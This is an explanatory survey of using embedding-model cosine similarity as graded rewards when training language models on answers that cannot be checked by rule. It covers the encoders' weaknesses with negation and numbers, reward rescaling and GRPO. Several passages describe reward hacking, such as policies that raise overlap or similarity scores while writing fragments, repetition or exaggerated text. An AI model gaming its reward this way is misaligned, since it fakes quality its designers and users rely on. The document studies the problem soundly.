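# Pretrained embedding models as a source of soft rewards for answers that cannot be checked

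## Unverifiable answers and the case for a graded reward

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. The model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. In training, the policy samples one or more answers to each prompt, and some procedure gives each answer a number, called the reward. An update to the model's weights then makes answers with high rewards more likely. Over thousands of prompts, these updates shift probability from low-scoring answers to high-scoring ones, so what the policy learns depends heavily on the source of the reward.

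For some tasks, a short program can supply the reward. If a maths problem has the answer 33, the program extracts the final number from the policy's answer and compares it with 33. If the task is to write a function that sorts a list, the program runs unit tests, which call the function on a few lists and check the output. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training open language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for this approach, in which a deterministic function checks the answer and the policy gets a fixed reward if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If the fixed reward is 1, the reward is binary.

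Most questions have no such program. For example, a school physics teacher might ask "Why is the sky blue?" and write this reference answer: "Air molecules scatter blue light far more than red light, so blue light reaches the eye from every part of the sky." One student writes: "Gas in the atmosphere bounces short wavelengths around much better than long ones, which is why we see blue wherever we look up." Another writes: "Air molecules absorb blue light far more than red light, so blue light fills every part of the sky." The first answer paraphrases the reference, while the second is fluent but gives the wrong mechanism, since absorption would remove blue light from the sky's colour. A policy learning to answer such questions will produce both kinds of answer, so training it requires a way to tell them apart.

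One way to score answers that cannot be checked is a soft reward, a graded score usually between 0 and 1 that can rank two answers even when neither is fully right. A pretrained embedding model can produce this score by measuring how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer.

### What "unverifiable" covers

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, call data unverifiable if no reasonably simple automatic procedure can verify the ground truth answer, though they concede that the boundary is often blurry. The term covers at least three situations, which call for different remedies.

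Sometimes a question has a written reference answer, but a correct answer can be phrased in many ways. The sky exercise is like this, and so are many school and university exam questions. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, analysed real exam questions and found that only 60.3% of the maths problems had a single-term numerical answer that a rule could check. Across many college subjects, the share fell to 45.4%. Their maths reference answers averaged between 34 and 54 words, depending on the school level, compared with about one word in GSM8K and MATH, two standard collections of maths problems. Long proofs are the extreme case because, even when a reference proof exists, a valid proof by another route can look nothing like it, and assessing it takes an expert.

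Quality is sometimes a matter of degree. Two explanations of the sky's colour can both be correct while one is much clearer, and a headline is more often judged by how apt it is than by whether it is true. A reference answer is still useful in these cases as an example of good work, though it is not the only right answer.

Sometimes there is no reference answer at all, as with a poem, a request for personal advice or an open research question. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for systems that check answers, represents a reference-based reward as R(q, gt, r), a function of the question, the ground truth and the response. It represents a reference-free reward as R(q, r), a function of only the question and the response.

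Embedding rewards work mostly for questions that come with a reference answer, because a similarity score requires a text to compare the answer with. The main exception is a task whose prompt contains the text the answer should resemble, such as rewriting a sentence in simpler words without changing its meaning.

### Where right-or-wrong marking breaks down

An exact-match rule gives both students 0, and so does a looser rule that looks for the reference anywhere inside the answer. Yan and colleagues tested math-verify, a widely used rule-based checker, on a set of answers of which half were correct. It classified 85.6% of the numerical answers correctly but only 51.6% of the free-form text answers, where random guessing would get 50%.

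*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes false negatives, where the checker rejects a correct answer, from false positives, where it accepts an incorrect one. The paraphrase about the sky is a false negative for any exact-match rule. If another sample for the same prompt happens to reproduce the teacher's wording, only that sample gets the reward, and the policy learns to imitate the wording.

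Hard questions pose a different problem. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati describes a model that makes 15 guesses at a problem and earns a reward for the correct ones. If all 15 are wrong, he says, "There is no learning signal whatsoever." A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries will get all 15 guesses wrong about 86% of the time. A soft reward can still rank the wrong answers, so an explanation of why the sky is blue that mentions scattering but garbles the rest earns more than one about reflections from the sea. How the update uses such rankings depends on the algorithm. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the most common one in this field, reinforces the answers that score above their group's mean.

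None of this helps if the ranking is wrong, and a careless graded score can be worse than a binary one. The simplest graded score is word overlap. Jaccard similarity, for instance, divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number of distinct words in either. For the two students it gives this:

| Answer | Exact match | Jaccard similarity to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase ("Gas in the atmosphere bounces ...") | 0 | 3/37 ≈ 0.08 |
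| Wrong answer ("Air molecules absorb ...") | 0 | 14/20 = 0.70 |

The exact-match rule cannot distinguish the two answers. Word overlap distinguishes them and prefers the wrong one by a wide margin.

Su and colleagues used Jaccard similarity as a soft reward in training and compared it with a binary rule that checked whether the reference appeared in the answer. With a basic policy-gradient algorithm, the binary rule raised accuracy on their maths test from 43.4% before training to 57.2%, while the Jaccard reward lowered it to 41.7%. They suspect that redundant words in otherwise correct answers lowered the Jaccard scores. They suggest the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings as a better soft reward, but did not test it.

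There is also a principled case for keeping rewards binary. According to Cai and colleagues, many systems round their rewards to 0 or 1 to reduce hacking of the verifier. Reward hacking means raising the score without raising true quality, which is whatever the designers want from an answer, and a score with many gradations offers more ways to do it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model of the same name that was trained cautiously, with rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks. For tasks without a reliable signal, the developers had people write supervised data and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps. Using a graded reward therefore needs justification, because it replaces a mark that is trustworthy where it exists with one that is always available but sometimes wrong.

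### Embeddings, and the machinery around them

An embedding is a list of numbers that a pretrained model uses to represent a text or an image, with related items placed close together. Cosine similarity measures this closeness by treating two lists as arrows and taking the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the sky exercise, the model embeds the reference and each student's answer, and the reward is the cosine similarity between the two. The paraphrase shares only three words with the reference but nearly all of its subject matter, so it has a fair chance of scoring high. The wrong answer is harder to score correctly because it is about the same things in almost the same words, and the method doesn't guarantee that swapping "scatter" for "absorb" will move the embedding far.

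The scorer, the model that produces the soft reward, is normally frozen, meaning its weights do not change while the policy trains. Freezing it keeps the scoring standard constant and saves compute, but the scorer will also keep missing any kind of error it could not detect at the start.

Partly for that reason, most set-ups charge the policy for straying. The charge is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. In the form that Tang and colleagues give, training maximises

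E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y an answer sampled from the policy, r the reward, π the policy's probabilities and π_ref those of a reference policy, typically the starting model. The number β sets the price. Su and colleagues used 0.01 and gave the mitigation of bias in the reward model as their reason. The starting model writes more or less ordinary prose, so a policy tethered to it pays for drifting towards strings that score well and that no teacher would accept.

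If reference answers exist, the policy can learn to reproduce them through supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in the reference, given the tokens before it. Many reinforcement learning runs start from a model already trained this way. One weakness is that the training loss penalizes wording that differs from the reference. In the sky exercise, it counts "bounce" as an error where the teacher wrote "scatter", however good the rest of the sentence is. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) identified a further weakness, exposure bias. The model only continues correct text during supervised training, but in use it has to continue its own text, and its mistakes accumulate.

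The advantage of reinforcement learning over fine-tuning varies by subject. In the experiment by Su and colleagues, fine-tuning on the reference answers scored 45.7% on maths, while reinforcement learning with the binary rule scored 57.2%. On the college subjects, the scores were much closer, at 23.1% and 24.2%. The setup also favoured reinforcement learning, because the fine-tuning data contained only answers, with no reasoning steps to imitate.

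### From word overlap to embeddings and back to reasoning models

Rewarding a model for resembling a reference is older than the current generation of language models. Ranzato and colleagues trained small networks for translation, summarisation and image captioning with BLEU and ROUGE-2 as rewards. BLEU measures how many of the short word sequences in an output also occur in the reference, with a penalty for brevity. ROUGE-2 measures how many of the reference's word pairs also occur in the output. Researchers already used both to grade finished systems, but neither is differentiable, so ordinary gradient training could not optimise them directly. Reinforcement learning could, because it needs only the score. But a random policy has almost no chance of producing a good sentence of 10 to 30 words from a vocabulary of ten thousand or more, so Ranzato and colleagues started from a supervised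 model.

Training a model to maximise overlap can raise its score while making its writing worse. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, rewarded a summariser of news articles with ROUGE-L, a variant based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share. The policy had the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores of the models they trained on that dataset, but human raters gave its summaries 4.18 out of 10 for readability, compared with 6.76 for the supervised model, and also rated them lower for relevance. One high-scoring summary ended in a series of fragments, some of them single words such as "In" and "And". Adding the supervised loss back into the objective raised readability to 7.04 but lowered ROUGE somewhat. The supervised loss kept the policy close to ordinary prose, much as the KL penalty does now.

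The same year, embeddings were used as a minor part of a reward. In *Sentence Simplification with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang and Lapata (2017) trained a model to rewrite sentences in plainer language. They combined rewards for simplicity (weight 1), fluency (weight 0.5), and the cosine between the embeddings of the original and rewritten sentences (weight 0.25). The cosine was meant to stop the model from losing the meaning as it simplified.

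Two papers from 2019 based their rewards mainly on embeddings. In *Beyond BLEU*, Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019) rewarded translations for the cosine similarity between their sentence embedding and that of the reference. They wanted a reward that was fairer to paraphrases and easier to learn from. BLEU gives no credit for synonyms and scores many candidate translations the same, so the policy cannot improve gradually through partly good translations. A continuous score separates those candidates. For German to English, training on the embedding score produced a higher BLEU (28.56) than training on BLEU itself (27.92), and human raters scored its translations highest for three of the four source languages. The exception was Turkish, where the starting model was weakest and the policy fell into repetition despite a length penalty in the reward. Wieting and colleagues had added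 that penalty because, in early trials without it, the policy produced long sentences full of repeated words.

Li, Lei and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a summarization model with BERTScore as the reward. BERTScore compares texts word by word rather than as wholes. It embeds each word in its context, pairs it with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. Human judges compared the model's summaries with those of a model trained on ROUGE plus a supervised loss. On one-sentence news summaries, they rated the BERTScore model's output more relevant in 45.4% of cases and less relevant in 27.2%, with ties in the rest. On longer summaries, they preferred it for fluency by 54.0% to 31.7%. The BERTScore model was trained without a supervised loss during the reinforcement stage,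 whereas the ROUGE model had needed one to stay readable. It did make some poor word choices, in one example replacing "takes victory" with "wins victory", a near-synonym that spoils the phrase.

Small-scale work continued to use the idea. *Efficient Unsupervised Sentence Compression by Fine-tuning Transformers with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared three pretrained scorers for checking whether a shortened sentence kept its meaning. Cosine similarity between separately computed embeddings did best on development data, ahead of two models that read both sentences together.

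The success of DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, revived the idea. The model learned to reason largely from rewards for correct answers, and a researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* calls it "quite influential" in the field. Its developers named tasks without a reliable reward as an open challenge, and other groups looked for rewards that would let them use the same training method outside maths and code. In *Shaping Explanations*, Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025) returned to cosine similarity as a reward. They trained a model with about eight billion parameters to explain answers to questions from the Italian medical-school entrance exam, and used a frozen encoder of 600 million parameters to compare each explanation with one that a tutor had written. They cite Li and colleagues as a forerunner, and they chose the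 embedding score because ROUGE rewards shared keywords, while a large language model prompted to grade the answers is slow, expensive and prone to bias.

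## How an embedding model scores an answer, and what the score misses

### From two texts to one number

To compare an answer with a reference, an embedding model, or encoder, first splits each text into tokens and produces a list of numbers for each token. In modern encoders, the list depends on the surrounding words, so "light" gets different numbers in "blue light" and "a light lunch". Pooling then combines the lists for each text into one. Mean pooling averages them position by position, max pooling keeps the largest number at each position, and some encoders use only the list for one designated token. The final list has the same length, often a thousand numbers or more, whether the text was a sentence or a page.

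The score is the cosine between the two pooled lists:

cos(a, r) = (a · r) / (‖a‖ ‖r‖)

Here a is the answer's embedding and r is the reference's. The dot product a · r multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds the results, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. For example, suppose an encoder produces two numbers per token. If the answer's two tokens are (1.0, 0.2) and (0.6, 1.0), mean pooling averages them to (0.8, 0.6). If the reference pools to (0.6, 0.8), both vectors have length 1 and the cosine is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96.

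These steps don't follow from any theory of meaning. In *Correlations between Word Vector Sets*, Zhelezniak, Shen and colleagues (2019) call cosine similarity a "somewhat arbitrary default". They worked with older embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers, and compared several similarity measures with human ratings of sentence pairs. After mean pooling, cosine and Pearson correlation performed almost identically. After max pooling, Pearson correlation did considerably better, because max pooling raises the average of the numbers in a list above zero and Pearson correlation subtracts that average before comparing lists. Cosine similarity can therefore work well with one pooling method and badly with another.

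### What contrastive training makes close

Encoders usually learn which texts belong together through contrastive training, which moves the embeddings of positive pairs closer together and those of negative pairs further apart. In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) needed a scorer for Tibetan, so they trained an encoder on Chinese sentences and their Tibetan translations. Each sentence and its translation formed a positive pair, and the other sentences in the same training batch served as negatives.

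Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Empathy-R1*, give a common form of the training loss, which they used for a model that answers people seeking mental health support:

loss = max(0, cos(q, a⁻) − cos(q, a⁺) + m)

Here q is the embedding of a question, a⁺ that of a good answer and a⁻ that of a bad one, while m is a margin the designers choose. Suppose m is 0.2, and the good answer has a cosine of 0.70 with the question and the bad one 0.60. The loss is then 0.60 − 0.70 + 0.2 = 0.10, and training moves the embeddings to widen the gap between the two cosines. Once the gap reaches 0.2, the loss is zero and this triple has no further effect on training.

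The loss depends only on the difference between two cosines, so a cosine of 0.8 has no fixed meaning. Which texts count as close depends on the training pairs. Negatives drawn at random from a batch are nearly always about a different subject, so an encoder can reduce their loss to zero by separating subjects. The data would need near-misses as negatives to make the encoder separate "scatter" from "absorb" in the sky exercise. A high cosine is therefore good evidence that two texts are about the same subject, but much weaker evidence that they make the same claim about it.

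Designers can check whether an encoder makes finer distinctions before they train with its scores. Zhang and colleagues wrote a small set of sentence pairs with different degrees of equivalence and found that the encoder gave higher scores to the more equivalent pairs. They call this a sanity check. It is a limited test because a small set written by the designers will mostly contain the distinctions they thought of.

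A single cosine also does not specify in what respect two texts are similar. In *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity*, Tu, Xu and colleagues (2024) relabelled part of a dataset in which people had rated the similarity of sentence pairs under a stated condition, such as "room type" or "number of people". The new labels differed from the originals on 55% of the pairs. Vague conditions and mistakes caused much of the disagreement, but people evidently struggle to rate similarity numerically even when they are told which respect matters.

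An exam question specifies which aspect of an answer matters. Tu and colleagues found that encoders do far better if they receive only the relevant part of each text. When they compared the embeddings of whole sentences plus the condition (the aspect to compare), without any training, the encoder's scores had almost no correlation with the human labels (about 0.01). They then had a language model extract from each sentence a short answer to a question such as "What is the room type?" and compared the embeddings of those answers. The correlation rose to 0.49 with a smaller encoder and 0.55 with a larger one. This suggests computing a reward from only the part of an answer that addresses the question, without the preamble.

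### Separate, joint and token-level comparison

All of this assumes separate encoding, in which the encoder processes each text without access to the other. This saves compute because a training program can embed the reference once and reuse the result for every sampled answer. But the encoder can't adjust how it compresses the reference to preserve the details that a particular answer gets wrong.

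A joint encoder takes both texts as one input and outputs a score. Its internal layers can relate "scatter" in the reference to "absorb" in the answer while both words are still available. This should make it more accurate, but it requires a full run of the model for every pair. In practice, it is not reliably more accurate. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned both kinds on roughly 1,800 sentence pairs, and the separate encoder's scores correlated better with human labels (0.72 against 0.43 for the larger model). The training set was small, and building both from SimCSE, an encoder designed for separate use, may have tilted the result. Still, it agrees with the 2022 work on sentence compression, where separately computed embeddings also did better.

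BERTScore, the word-by-word comparison that Li and colleagues used as a reward for summaries, sits between the two, since it encodes the texts separately but skips pooling. The average of the best matches for the reference's tokens is the recall:

R = (1/|r|) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(rᵢ, aⱼ)

where rᵢ and aⱼ are the token embeddings and |r| is the number of tokens in the reference. Precision, P, is the same calculation starting from the answer's tokens. The usual final score is F = 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are. Leaving out part of the reference lowers recall, and adding unrelated material lowers precision.

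Comparing tokens individually can still hide an error, because the score averages over all of them. Suppose a student copies the teacher's 22-word sentence about the sky but changes "scatter" to "absorb", the two verbs have a similarity of 0.6, and the other 21 words match perfectly. Recall and precision are then both (21 + 0.6)/22 ≈ 0.98. In a real encoder the score would be somewhat lower, because the changed verb would also slightly shift the embeddings of its neighbours. But the formula still gives the verb, which determines whether the answer is right, the same weight as "of". It also can match a token with one anywhere in the other text, so reversing cause and effect lowers the score only to the extent that it changes the token embeddings.

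### Turning a cosine into a reward

Raw cosines tend to bunch together. Pappone and colleagues, who trained a model to explain medical-school entrance questions, report that cosines were generally high among their explanations. The reason is easy to see with a simple model. Explanations of exam questions share a language, a register and a rough length, so their embeddings have a common component. If a share s of every embedding's squared length lies in this common direction, the cosine between two texts is

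s + (1 − s) · d

where d is the cosine between their distinctive parts. With s = 0.7, two explanations with nothing distinctive in common still score 0.70, and a pair with d = 0.5 scores 0.85. Everything of interest happens in the top third of the scale.

Bunching matters most when the similarity is one reward among several. Pappone and colleagues added theirs, without weights, to three others: 1 point for the correct multiple-choice answer, 1 for the required format and a reward for including a reasoning section. A cosine that varied only between 0.75 and 0.90 would barely register beside these. They therefore subtracted a baseline and stretched what was left:

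reward = c [cos(answer, reference) − cos(answer, average embedding)], with c = 4

The average embedding comes from a random set of texts in the dataset. If an answer has a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the reference and 0.70 with the average, its reward is 4 × (0.86 − 0.70) = 0.64. In practice, the reported rewards were never negative and covered the range from 0 to 1 well.

Zhang and colleagues used a threshold t instead. A cosine s at or below t earns 0, and a higher one earns

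(s − t)/(1 − t)

so that the reward climbs from 0 at the threshold to 1 for a perfect match. With s = 0.80 and an illustrative t of 0.60, the reward is 0.20/0.40 = 0.50. They set the threshold at the level the model had reached after a short round of supervised training, when its average cosines with the references were 0.56 for translations and 0.58 for headlines. The total reward was 1.5 times this score plus 1 point for staying in the target language. A multilingual encoder can give a high score to a text that mixes Tibetan and Chinese, hence the separate check.

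The corrections treat answers differently, as three invented cases show:

| Answer | Cosine with reference | Cosine with average | Baseline subtracted, c = 4 | Threshold, t = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close and specific | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Close but generic | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Poor | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0 |

Unlike the threshold formula, the baseline formula lowers the reward for answers that resemble explanations in general. This is useful because stock phrases are the easiest way to sound like an exam explanation. However, an exact copy of the reference does not necessarily get the highest reward. For unit vectors, the reward equals c times the dot product of the answer's embedding and the difference (reference − average), so it is highest when the embedding points in the direction of that difference, away from the average and past the reference. If the reference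 has a cosine of 0.70 with the average, a copy of it gets 4 × 0.30 = 1.2, while the best possible direction would get about 3.1. Ordinary text probably never has such an embedding, given how tightly explanations cluster, but the formula still favours answers that exaggerate what distinguishes the reference from the average.

Every answer below the threshold earns 0, so the formula cannot rank those answers, and the policy must already give reasonable answers when training starts. The right threshold also varies with the material, so one that separates good answers from bad ones in one subject may accept every answer in another. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) used SONAR, a multilingual sentence encoder, to detect text that departs from a given collection. The cut-off in cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) had to be 0.20 for answers about US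 federal regulations and 0.42 for sentences from literature.

### Scoring an answer without a reference

A single reference answer makes little sense for some requests. Yao and colleagues collected a dataset from Chinese counselling sites and forums, where people describe their troubles at length. Each post has about four replies on average, and any of them might be a good model to follow, so the researchers compared the embedding of the answer being scored with that of the question.

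They first trained the encoder with the contrastive loss to place questions near good replies, because an ordinary similarity model would give the highest score to a repeat of the question. The positive was a counsellor's reply. The negatives were replies that addressed the wrong emotion, stock sentences found throughout the collection, and replies to other questions. After this training, a high cosine means roughly that the answer resembles the kind of reply a counsellor gives to such a post.

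The encoder was trained to reject platitudes and misplaced emotions, but none of its negative examples cover warm, relevant replies that give harmful advice. There is therefore no particular reason to expect it to score such replies low.

Yao and colleagues gave an answer a reward of 1 if its cosine with the question exceeded a fixed threshold and 0 otherwise, rather than using the cosine itself as a soft reward. This discards the encoder's rankings within each group, many of which may be noise, and removes any incentive to raise the cosine further once an answer has passed.

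### Negation, numbers and small changes in long texts

If an encoder scores a wrong answer above a right one, rescaling the scores cannot correct the order. Under the threshold formula, for example, the answer with the higher cosine never gets a lower reward. Researchers can use fixed pairs of texts to test whether an encoder gets the order right, without training a policy.

Negation is the best-known problem. Kersting and colleagues took a 44-word sentence from the federal regulations that begins by saying "additional funding may be available" for certain grants. Changing "may be" to "may very well be" gave a SONAR similarity of 0.96 with the original, while changing it to "may not be" gave 0.98. The harmless edit lowered the similarity more than the one that reversed the meaning, possibly because it added two words and the negation added only one.

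Other encoders also handle negation poorly. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) compared a pair of paraphrases, which people had rated 0.96 for similarity, with a negated version. The paraphrase should have scored much higher than the negation, but the paper reports that most of the general-purpose encoders failed this test. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) describes a case closer to a reward, with a language model's response, a reference answer and the negation of that reference. The encoder, GTE-large-en-v1.5, correctly placed the response closest to the reference, but the negation came second among all the texts compared.

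Opposite statements can get similar embeddings even when they are short. Tu and colleagues found that OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 gave "No meat" and "Meat included" highly similar embeddings, and they blame the shared word. Dilution by surrounding words can't explain this result, because each text has only two words. The contrastive training described above explains it better, because it groups texts that mention meat when the alternatives are about something else.

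Embedding models also capture numerical details poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 encoders on a retrieval task that depends on such details. Average accuracy was 0.54, where guessing gives 0.50. Encoders built from large language models averaged 0.56, about five points above the older type. Accuracy also varied with the number's format, from 0.62 for decimals such as 0.5 down to chance for four-digit integers, and the encoders treated 8% and 0.08 differently although the two are equal.

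*Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) points to a cause. It compared the embedding similarity of pairs of numbers with their closeness in value and with the number of edits needed to turn one written form into the other. For 19 of 24 encoders, similarity followed written form more than value. Google's embeddinggemma-300m, which is built from a language model, had one of the strongest links to written form and one of the weakest to value. In written form, 340 is closer to 3,400 than to 339.9, so a student who gives the speed of sound as 3,400 metres per second instead of 340 could lose very little of the score.

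A small experiment by Kersting and colleagues shows the same problem. They used SONAR, which has a decoder that turns embeddings back into text. They added slight random noise to the embeddings of two sentences about the costs of a regulation and decoded the result ten times. The decoded text kept the main figure of $29 million and almost all of the wording. But the range given in brackets, $7.7 to $87 million, came back wrong all ten times, in one case as $7,700 to $8,700. Some of the error may come from the decoder, but embeddings that differ only trivially can still decode to very different numbers, and their cosine similarity would be close to 1. For answers that depend on a number, a rule that extracts and compares the number is the safer reward, and Pappone and colleagues did check the multiple-choice answer by exact match.

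The score can also miss a swap of the people or things in a sentence. With fixed word embeddings and mean pooling, "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" have exactly the same average, so their cosine is 1. Modern encoders adjust each word's embedding to its context before pooling, so the two averages differ, but how much they differ depends on whether training rewarded the distinction. Replacing one name with another changes the set of words, so it changes the average at least slightly even with fixed embeddings.

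How much an error changes the embedding depends on the answer's length. If mean pooling averages n token embeddings and an edit changes one of them, the average moves by only 1/n of that change. The same error therefore shifts the embedding of a 400-token answer one-twentieth as much as that of a 20-token answer, before counting any effect on neighbouring tokens. Encoders also accept a limited number of tokens, and many programs silently drop the rest, so a wrong conclusion beyond the limit has no effect on the score. One remedy is to keep answers short; Zhang and colleagues capped theirs at 256 tokens.

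### Whether the fault lies in the embedding or the cosine

If encoders discard negation, only a better encoder will help, but if they retain it and the cosine doesn't capture it, a different way of comparing embeddings might be enough. This dispute is sharpest over CLIP, a model that learned from captioned photographs to place images and texts in one shared space. CLIP is also used to score agents that act in visual environments.

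Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that the geometry itself is at fault. They write t(x) for the embedding of a text about x, with every embedding scaled to length 1, and set conditions that an ideal space should meet. One is that a text should be less similar to its own negation than any other text is:

t(x) · t(¬x) < t(y) · t(¬x)

A parallel condition applies to images. Another is that two negated concepts should be closer together than the concepts themselves, since "not a dog" and "not a car" both apply to almost everything:

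t(x) · t(y) < t(¬x) · t(¬y)

The point on a sphere least similar to t(x) is the one directly opposite, so the rule about negation, combined with the other requirements, implies that t(¬x) = −t(x). Then t(¬x) · t(¬y) = (−t(x)) · (−t(y)) = t(x) · t(y). But the rule about negated concepts requires one of these products to be larger than the other, so no arrangement of the points can satisfy both rules.

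They derive a similar result for attributes. If the embedding of a scene with two objects is roughly the sum of its parts, then a red car with a black ball has roughly the same embedding as a black car with a red ball. On one benchmark of such scenes, a standard CLIP model chose the right description 22.2% of the time, while random guessing would score 25%.

The proof is valid under its assumptions, but they are demanding. They require "The sky is not blue" to be less similar to "The sky is blue" than a sentence about teapots is, and it is far from obvious that it should be. A reward only requires the paraphrase to score above the negation, which many arrangements allow, such as a paraphrase at 0.95 and a negation at 0.50. The theorem rules out a perfect space but does not show how well an imperfect one could rank answers.

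In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem mainly to the comparison. In their tests, when CLIP was given a plain label such as "a dog", it ranked an image with the object above one without it 88% of the time. Given "no dog", it ranked the image without the object first only 11.2% of the time. Five fine-tuned versions, most of which targeted negation, did so between 9.3% and 19.0% of the time.

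Then they split the text embedding for "no dog" into a part that lies along the embedding of "a dog" and a remainder. The remainder alone ranked images correctly 68% of the time, so the embedding contained usable information about the negation, but the dog part outweighed it. When they multiplied the remainder by larger and larger factors, accuracy on negated queries rose from 12% to about 66%. For "neither A nor B", though, the remainder pointed the wrong way, ranking images correctly only 17% of the time, so amplifying it did not help. Their reply to the pessimistic geometric argument therefore holds for simple negation but fails for at least one compound form.

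Both groups keep the encoder and change the comparison. Alshehri and colleagues score each concept separately and apply the logic outside the model. If "dog" scores p, then "no dog" scores 1 − p, which was right 88.7% of the time. Kang and colleagues compare every word with every patch of the image and train a small network to read the resulting grid. Their best version scored 48.6% on a negation benchmark where chance is 25%, compared with 41.5% for the CLIP model it was built on. Applying logic outside the model only works if something has already identified the concepts and the operator in the text. Alshehri and colleagues tested it on queries with one or two concepts, which are much easier to separate into concepts and operators than an exam answer of several sentences.

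Text encoders also seem to capture information that the cosine doesn't use. Kersting and colleagues used SONAR's decoder to decode the midpoint between the embeddings of two reviews, one describing terrible food and slow service and the other excellent food and prompt service. The output described excellent food and slow service, so the embeddings evidently contained both judgements.

In a larger test, they had a language model rewrite the second sentence in pairs of consecutive sentences from the regulations, sometimes keeping the meaning and sometimes contradicting or distorting it. Each detection method could leave half the cases undecided. One method embedded the two sentences together and took the cosine distance to the nearest stored passage. Among the cases it decided, it caught 75% of the rewrites that changed the meaning. Another method used the same encoder and also a cosine, but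 embedded the sentences separately and compared the step from one to the next. It caught 93%. Part of the gain may come from embedding less text at a time. That would make a reward easier to improve, since splitting an answer into sentences is easier than building a better encoder.

### The limit set by the reference

Even a perfect encoder would measure only how close an answer is to the reference. Pappone and colleagues acknowledge that both the encoder and the quality of the reference explanations limit the quality of their reward.

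A correct answer scores poorly if it is unlike the reference. Another student might explain the blue sky by saying that small molecules scatter light in proportion to the fourth power of its frequency. This is right, and more informative than the teacher's sentence, but the teacher never mentioned frequencies or powers. An answer that restates the teacher's points with one of them wrong could easily be closer to the reference. The encoder would be working as intended in both cases, because this student's explanation does differ in content from the teacher's.

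Using several references per question reduces the problem if the scores are combined sensibly. Yao and colleagues averaged the scores over all the available human replies when they evaluated their finished model by word overlap. Used as a reward, however, an average can favor vague answers. Suppose two good references take different approaches. An answer that closely follows one of them might score 0.90 against it and 0.50 against the other, for an average of 0.70, and lose to a vague answer that scores 0.72 against both. Taking the higher of the two scores would favor the first answer, 0.90 to 0.72, but one bad reference would then be enough to reward a bad answer.

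Errors in the reference are worse than gaps, because training on the reward teaches the model to repeat them. None of these formulas checks an answer against the facts. If the teacher had written that the sky reflects the blue of the sea, an answer repeating this would score close to the maximum, and a student who explained scattering correctly would score lower.

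## How a graded score changes the policy

### From scores to advantages

GRPO never uses a reward directly. The training program samples a group of answers to one prompt, scores each of them, and converts every score r into an advantage:

A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, so it measures how much the scores in the group differ. The update then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage.

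Suppose the policy writes four explanations of the blue sky and a binary checker rejects them all. Every reward is 0, the same as the group mean, so the policy learns nothing from the group, as in Kambhampati's example of 15 wrong guesses. The same happens when every answer is correct. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call both kinds of group silent. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of G answers is silent with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For 215,608 maths problems with measured success rates, they calculate that 44% of groups of 8 would be silent.

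An embedding scorer can separate the same four explanations. Suppose it gives them 0.62, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.70. The mean is 0.64 and the standard deviation about 0.045, which leads to these advantages:

| Score | Distance from the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | −0.02 | −0.45 |
| 0.66 | +0.02 | +0.45 |
| 0.58 | −0.06 | −1.34 |
| 0.70 | +0.06 | +1.34 |

In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) used this formula with several graded scorers, also with four answers per group. They argue that GRPO suits open-ended questions because it can learn from any numerical score, including one that places answers on a spectrum.

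An advantage of +1.34 shows only that an answer scored higher than the others in its group. The fourth explanation would get the same advantage whether it was excellent or the least bad of four poor attempts. The formula also fixes the total strength of the signal, because the squared advantages average exactly 1 in any group whose scores are not all equal.

Shifting or stretching all the scores in a group therefore changes nothing if the score is the only reward. Adding 0.2 to every score raises the mean by 0.2, and doubling every score doubles the standard deviation, so both changes cancel when the scores are normalized. Pappone and colleagues multiplied their baseline-corrected cosines by 4. This factor would have had no effect without their other rewards, but the baseline would still have mattered because it differed between answers.

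### Small differences in close groups

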